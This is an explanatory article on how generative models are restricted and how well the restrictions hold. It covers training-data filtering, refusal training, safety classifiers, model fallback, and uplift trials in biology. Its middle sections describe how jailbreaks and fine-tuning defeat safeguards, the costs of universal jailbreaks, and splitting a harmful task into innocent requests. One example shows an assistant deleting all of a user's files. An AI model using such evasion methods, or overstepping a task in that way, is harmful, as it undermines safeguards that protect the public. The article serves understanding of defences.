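# Restricting what generative AI models may produce: safety, and misuse by those who control the restrictions

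## What does it mean to restrict a generative model, and who does it?

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request. Its developer first trains it to learn the patterns in a very large collection of text or images, then gives it shorter, further training so that it follows instructions and answers like an assistant. The chatbots that most people use have content restrictions, which stop the model from producing certain content or make it produce a weaker or altered version. Companies set most of these restrictions and governments require some, and both usually give safety as the reason.

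Suppose a pharmacology student asks Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic, how to alter a toxin from snake venom so that it lowers blood pressure for longer. People can have good reasons to ask this. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating venom components that make human blood pressure crash. But a poisoner might want the same answer. Someone else's decision can stop or change the reply at several points before it reaches the student.

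When a student signs in to a chatbot and asks a question, the first restrictions can depend on the account, which the company that runs the chatbot may have marked as belonging to a verified researcher, a likely child or someone who has tried to misuse the service before. The software then adds a system prompt before the question, with instructions from the company that the student usually never sees. Next, separate AI systems called safety classifiers check requests or answers and block or reroute those they judge dangerous. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, these checks cover every request and everything else the model reads, including files and web search results, so a document can trigger a block even when the student's own words would not.

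The biology topics that trigger the checks include toxicology and molecular design, so the student would probably get no answer from Fable. The service would instead rerun the question on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, tell the student about the switch, and label the reply with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus until the student switches back. If the student has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses, and the student can reword the question or send it to a weaker model.

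If the question gets past the classifiers, Fable's training shapes its response. The model may decline, or it may explain how venom toxins act but leave out the laboratory steps. It can't draw on anything its developer removed from the training data, however the student phrases the question. A classifier can still cut the reply off partway, and Anthropic then charges for the text produced so far.

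### Five places, and who holds them

A restriction can therefore sit in the training data, the training after the main run, the system prompt, classifiers around the model, or the rules attached to an account. Its location considerably affects how deeply the restriction is built into the model and who can change it.

Only the developer can filter the training data, because filtering requires running and paying for the whole training process. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how censors could use AI safety methods, rate this as both the most demanding and the deepest kind of control. A model can't produce information that was removed from its training data unless later training or the user's message supplies it. Filtering also has modest uses. OpenAI filtered the data for its GPT-6 Astra model partly to reduce the personal information in it, according to the company's *GPT-6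 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model.

Training a model after the main run costs less than the main run itself. This later stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Because the training changes the model itself, every copy of the model has its effects. Only the developer controls this stage, unless it publishes the model's parameters (the numbers that training produced). The model is then called open-weight, and anyone with enough computing power and skill can train it further and undo or replace what the developer taught it.

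Writing a system prompt takes little skill and almost no money, and it works immediately. With system prompts, the developer shares control with any company that builds a product on the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, sets the order of authority. Rules that nobody can override in a conversation come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, then from the company that built the app, then from the user. Instructions at each level apply only if the levels above allow them. A business that runs a homework app can therefore keep the model on homework, and a teenager using the app may not know that the instruction exists.

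Whoever runs a service controls its classifiers, and an app maker can add its own filters to the developer's. *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) notes that Snapchat took precautions of this kind after it launched its My AI chatbot. A filter doesn't have to use AI. Gahntz also describes how the image generator Midjourney once used a list of banned words for reproductive anatomy and produced no picture for anyone who typed "cervix".

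Account rules determine which restrictions apply to which users. A company can suspend an account, or tighten or loosen the model's restrictions for one group of people. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests when they come from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk. Anthropic loosens restrictions for some life scientists through a verification program that gives them safeguards permitting more biology.

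Whoever can set or change a restriction in any of these places is a controller of the model. That means the developer, a company that deploys the model in its own product, or a government that can compel either one. Governments typically don't build these models, as Ball and Hackemann point out, and they act mainly through law. But a government that can use the law to give orders to a developer can set or change restrictions in all five places.

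Users have very little control over a model's restrictions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules from defaults, which users may change. Someone who asks for a mocking "roast" will generally get one, because the rule against abuse is a default, but no wording entitles anyone to help with a bomb. The published rules also don't cover all of a chatbot's restrictions. OpenAI explains that the Spec describes the model, and that the product around it has further layers, including monitoring and policy enforcement.

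Sites that host model files can restrict models more crudely, by blocking downloads. In 2022 a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notorious far-right message board, to the hosting site Hugging Face. Gahntz recounts that Hugging Face blocked the download after some internal discussion, and that some of the site's members accused it of censorship.

### Four aims that go by the name of safety

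The rule that catches the snake-venom question is there to prevent crimes and attacks. Anthropic built its biology classifiers because it was concerned that someone could use Fable to develop a biological weapon, and it launched them knowing they would also catch a great many harmless questions, mistakes known as false positives. A model can answer some questions about a topic and refuse others. In OpenAI's published sample answers, the model confirms that the Ebola virus is on the US government's list of regulated pathogens but refuses to explain how to grow a larger quantity of a pathogen from a tiny sample.

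Other restrictions protect the user. When OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, Astra has tighter limits on sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods, and is trained not to engage in romantic roleplay. An adult mistaken for a teenager would presumably face the same limits. OpenAI continues to change these rules. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it revised the Model Spec in August 2026, partly to clarify how a model should relate to teens.

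Developers also have to obey the law wherever they operate. For example, OpenAI wants its models to decline when a user asks for the full lyrics of a song still under copyright. Chinese law restricts far more. Ball and Hackemann report that rules the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in 2023 require generated content to align with "socialist core values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. A Chinese developer whose chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre is complying with these rules.

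Developers also restrict models to protect themselves from lawsuits and embarrassment, and they are fairly open about this. One of the three goals in the Model Spec is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from its models, Askell and Carlsmith write that the company's more specific guidelines may reflect "commercial viability, legal constraints, or reputational factors". But they advise against training a model to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even in the unusual case where this does the person no good, because the model might come to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

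In practice the aims overlap. A model that refuses to give self-harm instructions protects the user, may satisfy a statute and may spare its developer a lawsuit. The user sees the same refusal whichever reason mattered most. But a rule's aim determines how to judge its success. A rule against help with bioweapons works if it leaves would-be attackers further from having a weapon, while a rule meant to prevent embarrassment works if no embarrassing screenshot circulates. The second kind can succeed without making anybody safer, which is why some restrictions are called "safety theater".

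### Restricting a model and aligning it

Researchers often use "alignment" for everything described so far. Ball and Hackemann do, and count system prompts and classifiers among alignment methods. But they quote a wider definition from earlier work, in which alignment "aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values". Restricting a model means limiting what it produces, whereas aligning it means giving it aims that match what people intend, and a developer can succeed at one and fail at the other.

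OpenAI distinguishes "misaligned goals", where a model pursues the wrong goal, from "harmful instructions", where a user wants help with something like a violent act. In its example of misaligned goals, a user tells an assistant to clean up the desktop, and the assistant deletes all the files. This could happen even with every restriction in place and working. A classifier that looks for malware or weapons wouldn't flag it, because the request was harmless and the assistant produced no forbidden content. To prevent such mistakes, OpenAI wants the model to notice when an action depends on a guess about what the user meant, and to ask. It wants the model to respond to harmful instructions by refusing or giving a safe partial answer.

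Safeguards outside the model divide in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists content filters, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, separately from sandboxing, which keeps an AI agent from acting directly on the world. Of these two, only sandboxing would have prevented the loss of the files. In preparing Astra, OpenAI likewise planned separately for malicious users and for a model that takes unauthorized actions with no malicious person involved.

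A model can also do what its user intends while having practically no restrictions. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) built such models at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They hired crowdworkers to talk with a model and choose between two possible replies at each turn. Some workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model into harm, for instance by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply so that training could steer the model away from it. Models trained only on the helpfulness choices did what users wanted, even when users wanted help with a bank robbery. Bai and colleagues got models to refuse such requests by adding the harmfulness choices, using the same training method.

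A developer aligning a model must decide whose intentions count. OpenAI says it wants its models to follow the ranking of instructions in the Model Spec, with OpenAI's rules at the top, rather than pursue the benefit of humanity on their own judgment. This gives people a way to predict and correct the model. It also means that a model that is well aligned in this sense carries out whatever restrictions its controller sets.

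Some researchers have worried about the public confusing restriction with alignment. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, feared that people frustrated by timid chatbots would come to see alignment as "making AI systems inoffensive" and turn against it. In reply, Stephen Casper did not object to that concern, but he disputed the idea that work on catastrophic AI risks is separate from work on present-day systems.

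Refusal training works the same way whether the forbidden subject is a nerve agent or a massacre, and a classifier's owner chooses what it is trained to find. Whether restrictions reduce harm is therefore a separate question from what their controller can do with them.

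## How do the restrictions work, and how well do they hold?

### Leaving material out of the training data

A language model is trained on more text than its developer's staff could read, so software has to filter the text. The developer first decides what knowledge to keep out of the model, for example how to make a virus spread more easily. A program then searches every document for words that usually appear alongside such knowledge. Deleting every match would also remove newspaper reports about epidemics, so a classifier can check the matches and delete only those that contain dangerous knowledge. The developer trains the model on the remaining documents.

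O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how long the effect lasts. They removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Then they attacked the models by fine-tuning them (training them further on chosen examples) on the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of such text (a token is a word or part of a word). They outperformed existing protections added after the main training run by more than a factor of ten, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

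However, the filtered models could still use dangerous facts that appeared in the prompt. A chatbot that searches the web can find facts its developer removed from the training data, so filtering protects best when the model cannot look things up. The models were also small, and a much stronger one might work out a missing fact from the biology and chemistry left in its training data.

Filtering seems to hold less well in models that work with protein or DNA sequences than in language models. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning could in some cases quickly restore the excluded knowledge. The developers of Evo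 2, a DNA model, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. But anyone who downloads a model can train it on the excluded data if that data is public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* therefore describes filtering as slowing or deterring attackers rather than blocking them.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried filtering on a far larger language model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing it for download in autumn 2026. The model had become steadily better at breaking into software during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material scattered through the general training data and to security exercises in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding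 tasks.

To measure the effect, Moonshot gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real programs such as the Linux kernel, with the source code and a short hint. The model passed a task if it ran code of its choosing on the target within three attempts. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. On the same test, the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, and a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

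The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of the model's gain over Kimi K3. Part of the reason may be that the new model started from Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training on top, so whatever K3 had already learned about security presumably stayed in. Hacking also consists mostly of reading code closely and noticing mistakes, and a developer can't remove those skills without making the model a worse programmer. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do. By its own figures it succeeded, since the unfiltered version would have scored above DeepSeek's model and the released one scored below it.

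### Teaching a model to refuse

Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves the knowledge in the model. When the training uses human preferences, people first choose between two replies, as they did for Bai and colleagues. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would score any reply. The chatbot then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If people consistently preferred a polite refusal to instructions for a robbery, the chatbot comes to refuse to help with robberies, including ones that nobody asked about during training.

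Human choices are slow to collect, and the policy behind them is hard to see because it is spread across thousands of separate judgments. A developer can instead write its rules down and have a model apply them. The model drafts a reply, criticises the draft against a rule and rewrites it, or it picks whichever of two drafts follows the rules better. Training then continues as before, with the model's judgments in place of the people's. This is cheaper, and it makes the policy easy to read and change. Editing a few sentences and training again will alter what the next version declines.

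Either way, the result is a strong habit, and a jailbreak is an input that gets around it. Jailbreaks generally work by making a forbidden request look different from the requests the model learned to refuse. They often succeed when the model has no other safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried jailbreaks from an automated test set on a Claude model protected only by its own training, and it refused 14% of them. Anyone who can download a model's parameters can also remove the refusals more directly, by training the model further.

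### Classifiers that check requests and answers

Because refusal training fails so easily, developers add separate classifiers to their strongest models. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic began building theirs with a list of written rules, which they call a constitution, naming both forbidden and permitted subjects. In their example for chemical weapons, the forbidden subjects include buying and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry and naming common medications. Without the permitted list, a classifier tends to treat the whole subject as forbidden.

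The next step is to turn the rules into training examples. Sharma and colleagues used a model without refusal training to write requests on every subject in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and disguised them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generated new attacks. The researchers added many ordinary harmless requests to reduce false positives, then trained two classifiers on the whole collection, one for requests and one for answers.

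The request classifier checks the user's message before the model replies. The answer classifier's task is harder, because chatbots show their answers as they write them and the service can't take back words already on the screen. After every token, the classifier estimates from the text so far the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones.

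Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, including some experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But this version also refused too many harmless requests for a paid product.

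A later version of the classifiers was far more usable, and the researchers tested it on automated attacks instead of human ones. It blocked over 95% of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unprotected model. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the service took 23.7% more computing. These results are often quoted together with those of the earlier test against people, although that test was of a different version, which held out for thousands of hours but refused too much.

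Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of this gap. They first had human red-teamers attack the older design, with its threshold set to refuse only 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. In 695,000 queries, the red-teamers found 13 attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. Four of these attacks worked on all eight, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. The lower refusal rate probably helps explain why this version broke when the early one had not.

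Many of these attacks exploited having one classifier that saw only the request and another that saw only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single classifier that reads the request and answer together. Red-teamers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, about half the earlier rate, though this comparison is rough because they would have found only about four at the old rate. One of the two attacks worked on all eight questions, after 100 hours of effort.

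This design used about 50% more computing than the one it replaced, because a larger model now checked the answers. The researchers therefore split the work between a small classifier that checks all traffic and a larger one that checks only what the first flags, about a tenth of the total. The small classifier can be oversensitive, because its flags lead to a second check and not to a refusal. Together with newer models and other savings, this cut the computing by a factor of 5.4. Red-teamers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries, compared with the ten or eleven expected at the oldest design's rate, and no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts working outside the prize competition found universal jailbreaks for this version, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

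The final version saves more computation by reusing what the main model has already computed. At every token, the model produces long lists of numbers that represent what the text is about. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The model produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word in an innocent sentence would not trigger it. The final version uses one probe for the first check, and a second probe together with a separate classifier for the second.

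This version used a fortieth as much computation as the single classifier that read requests and answers together. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic when the researchers ran it silently. In over 1,700 hours of testing, red-teamers found no attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. They also found weaknesses in it at a lower rate than in any other system in the study.

Even when an attack succeeds, having to answer in a disguised way often makes the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. The gap between the two scores concerned the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

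### Why a good filter still stops mostly harmless requests

If harmful requests are rare enough, most of the requests a classifier stops will be harmless, even when its false-positive rate is low. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It stops 95 harmful requests and misses five, but it also stops about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in fifty of the requests it stops are harmful.

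These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. If b is the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is s·b ÷ (s·b + f·(1 − b)). When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so halving f would nearly double the share of correct flags, while catching every harmful request instead of 95% would hardly change it.

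This is why a second check helps. Suppose a slower, more thorough classifier checks only the 5,095 flagged requests and keeps 98% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones.

| | Harmful requests stopped (of 100) | Harmless requests stopped | Share of stopped requests that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 95 | about 5,000 | about 2% |
| Both checks | about 93 | about 250 | about 27% |

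With the second check, the service makes two fewer correct blocks but avoids blocking about 4,750 harmless users. Even so, nearly three out of four people it blocks have done nothing wrong. The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and two classifiers trained on the same written rules could easily misjudge the same innocent question. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers seem to detect partly different signs of harm, which is why combining them worked better than using either alone.

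At the measured rate of 0.05%, the final system would flag 500 requests in a million, so at most 500 could be false positives. But this system screens only for help with a few kinds of weapon. A developer that wants to cover all of virology or all of hacking has to flag many more requests.

### Passing a flagged request to a weaker model

A service can reduce the harm from false positives by giving flagged users a lesser answer instead of none. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model had visible classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a copy of it). At launch, flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic at first applied another safeguard, against people building rival models, without telling anyone, but made it visible within days.

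The method is based on the idea that the danger comes from the strongest model's extra ability. Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, according to Anthropic, and the weaker model can't, so a malicious user whose request is sent to the weaker model gains less. A student whose harmless question is sent there still gets a competent reply. The weaker model also has its own safety systems and may refuse.

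Which model takes over now depends on the subject. Biology questions, like the one about snake venom, go to Opus 5, while requests for offensive hacking techniques still go to the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's help page. Opus 5 is itself too strong for some hacking requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, it may hand over to Opus 4.8 when a user asks it to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or to test a network by attacking it. Opus 5 still helps with writing secure code and searching source code for flaws. Anthropic blocks outright any requests that try to extract a Fable model's hidden reasoning.

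Companies that build their own products on Fable have to arrange the switch themselves. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes two ways to do this, one on Anthropic's servers and one in the company's own software. A company that sets up neither gets a notice that the request stopped, and its customers may see no answer.

Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that over 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch. This is weak evidence that the classifiers are precise, because most people never ask about viruses or malware. A classifier could flag every biology question and still leave 95% of sessions alone. Anthropic's classifiers came close to doing that at launch, and complaints about harmless questions being flagged began almost at once.

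Anthropic's account of the repair, published in August, shows how much a developer's choice of where to draw the line affects harmless questions. Biology questions range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, with questions that could serve either purpose in between. Anthropic wants to block the harmful and the dual-use ones. Since a classifier can't find that border exactly, the company also blocks harmless questions close to it as a safety margin. At launch this margin covered nearly all harmless biology questions. Over several weeks the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with outside experts, spelled out the harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests the number of biology switches fell by about 85%.

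Most of the questions that Fable had been refusing were therefore ones that Anthropic saw no need to block. The company had accepted this because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. It checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement doesn't give the rate at which the classifier misses them. Users can therefore see that the filter blocks fewer harmless requests, but they have to take the company's word that it still stops harmful ones as well as before.

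### How long the defences last

Developers test their own safeguards, and so do outsiders, who have less reason to judge them favorably. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer one for some kinds of malicious request. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours, though his team still broke every system it tried.

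Davies also found almost no connection between how capable a model is and how well it resists. Differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). Safeguards improve when a developer works on them, not automatically as models become more capable, which would explain why protection still varies so much between companies.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, measures this variation in money. Researchers attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything the researchers tried, and they found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Jailbreaking Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro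 cost less than $300, which is all an attacker would need to spend if any of the four models would do.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against more recent models. For help with chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. But attackers can try repeatedly. If every attempt were independent, fifty would give an even chance of at least one success against Astra, and twelve would do the same against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists an attack once will often resist it again, and a developer that notices a stream of attacks can close the account. Even so, the rate per attempt understates a persistent attacker's chance of success.

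Persistent attacks are also starting to require less expert work. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours an expert had to spend on an attack were a real obstacle. An automated attack replaces those hours with computing costs, though someone still has to know how to build it.

Jailbreaks also vary in seriousness. One that extracts a single vague paragraph matters less than one that removes a model's safeguards. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, modelled on the one security engineers use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale rates a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to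 use. Such a scale would make a developer's statement that its model was jailbroken more informative.

### What a filter cannot read in a request

All of this evidence concerns obviously harmful questions, but many dangerous requests are not obviously harmful. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can only make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could type exactly the same question about growing it.

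No improvement to the classifier would separate these two people, because it always makes the same decision about the same text. Blocking the question turns away the researcher, and allowing it helps the attacker. Better training can help the classifier distinguish a question about symptoms from one about growing a virus, because the wording differs, but it can't reveal a purpose that isn't in the text. Asking users for their reasons helps only a little, since a liar can give a good reason as easily as an honest person, and Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers already know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. To treat the two people differently, a developer needs information about them from outside the conversation, such as where they work.

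People can also get around restrictions by dividing a harmful task into harmless requests. A person preparing a fraud might ask for a polite payment reminder, then a translation of it, then a web page with a form for card details. Shops ask for all three every day. A classifier that judges each request separately will correctly pass each one, because none is harmful on its own and only the fraudster knows how they will be combined.

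Reading whole conversations helps when all the parts of a task appear in one conversation, and the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built catch some attacks that way. A developer can also look for patterns in everything an account has asked over several weeks. But it then has to keep and search records of what people ask, and the more requests it combines, the more innocent combinations will look suspicious. It also sees only its own service. If the same person takes one part of the task to a second developer's chatbot and runs another part on an open-weight model at home, neither developer has anything to flag.

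## Do restrictions reduce harm in the world?

Even a classifier that blocks many dangerous requests prevents no harm if the people it blocks get the same help elsewhere. Whether a restriction reduces harm therefore depends on the model's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing technology already makes possible. If a poisoner could learn just as much from a library book, a chatbot's refusal delays the poisoner by a few hours without preventing the poisoning.

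### Counting the harm a restriction prevents

The harm that a restriction averts depends on how many people attempt something harmful, how far the restriction lowers their chance of success, and how much damage each success does:

harm averted = attempts × (success rate without the restriction − success rate with it) × damage per success

The second success rate is easy to get wrong because it has to include people who evade the filter or switch to another model, as well as those who carry on without AI.

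Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year use a chatbot to try to break into small companies, and that 10% of them succeed when it helps them freely. Each break-in costs the victim $50,000. The developer then adds a classifier. A fifth of the attackers get past it with a jailbreak and still succeed 10% of the time. Two-fifths switch to a rival's model that is nearly as good, and 8% of them succeed. The other two-fifths use search engines and manuals instead, and 4% of them succeed.

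The success rate with the restriction is the average across all these people: (0.2 × 10%) + (0.4 × 8%) + (0.4 × 4%) = 6.8%. The classifier therefore prevents 1,000 × (10% − 6.8%) = 32 break-ins a year, which would have cost $1.6 million. A developer that assumed everyone it blocked gave up would claim to have prevented 80 break-ins and $4 million in losses.

| Invented case | Success rate with the restriction | Break-ins prevented | Damage averted |
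|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 6.8% | 32 | $1.6 million |
| Nobody can jailbreak the model, and the former jailbreakers split evenly between the other two routes | 6.0% | 40 | $2.0 million |
| Jailbreaks still work, but no other model helps | 5.2% | 48 | $2.4 million |
| Everyone who is blocked switches to an equally good model | 10% | 0 | $0 |

In this example, a perfect classifier would prevent eight more break-ins and having no helpful rivals would prevent sixteen more, but the developer controls only the classifier.

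The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, but when a tool makes something easy, some people try it who otherwise wouldn't have. A restriction that deters them prevents more harm than the formula shows.

Some successful misuses do far more damage than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten groups in a decade try to start an epidemic that would kill a million people, and a restriction cuts each group's chance of success from 0.2% to 0.1%. The restriction saves 10,000 lives per decade on average, even though nearly every decade would have no epidemic with or without it. Developers restrict biology heavily because a single success could kill so many people, but successes are so rare that nobody can check from the historical record whether the restrictions are justified.

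### What AI adds for a novice in biology

Researchers can run an uplift trial, a method borrowed from medicine. As *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains, one group works on a task with a model, a control group works without it, and researchers take the difference in performance as evidence of what the model contributes. A restriction could reduce the performance of people like the participants by roughly that difference at most, because the control group has no AI, while a real attacker can look for a jailbreak or another model. The results also depend heavily on who takes part, how long they have and what the task is.

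In an early trial, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). But the trial used models from the summer of 2023.

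Newer models help a great deal with biology that people do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 biology novices on problems from eight collections, including tests on virology and human pathogens. The ten with backgrounds in subjects such as English or philosophy took the written tests, and the 47 with science or engineering backgrounds did the coding tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). About nine in ten participants reported little difficulty in obtaining risky information, so the models' safeguards evidently hindered them very little.

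Laboratory work also requires practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet without AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

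Nobody taught the participants the techniques or gave them instructions. Their five tasks together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They also had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, so AI made no significant difference to the main result. It may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% grew the cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. Those who succeeded with AI also did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated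 that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

That range is wide because so few participants finished the central tasks. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would finish them without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it is stronger evidence against a dramatic effect than against a smaller one that would still be useful.

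The participants' experience suggests why the models helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from a written description. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences, and novices couldn't tell they were wrong. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The models have also improved considerably since the trial. The trial is good evidence that restricting the models of mid-2025 would have stopped few complete beginners, but it is much weaker evidence about a biology graduate using a model from late 2026.

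Gupta and colleagues, who work mostly at Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, tested how well people could plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks with and without an AI model. The participants had at most a little training in the relevant science. One group planned an attack with a search engine, another used the model from the start, and a third planned without the model and revised the plan with its help the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

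The model-assisted plans were sometimes rated as highly as an expert's instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks. An alarming answer is therefore poor evidence by itself that a model makes a novice more capable, because a determined novice may be able to assemble much the same plan from the internet, or may fail at some other step. The result also means that a developer could reasonably restrict some weapons topics more tightly than others.

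Developers are starting to assess new models by comparing them with other models. Before releasing Beam, its developers ran a small trial to see whether it helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did, which anyone can already download. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a lower score for Beam, but the sample was small, one result was an extreme outlier and the difference was not statistically significant. The developers concluded that neither model offers material help to novices. The trial doesn't support that conclusion, because a small study that finds no clear difference between two models can't show that both are harmless.

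Comparing a new model with what people already have is the right way to measure its marginal risk, but that baseline rises with every release. If each developer shows that its model adds only a little risk beyond the last one, the small increases can add up to a large one that no developer had to justify.

### What AI can now do to a computer network

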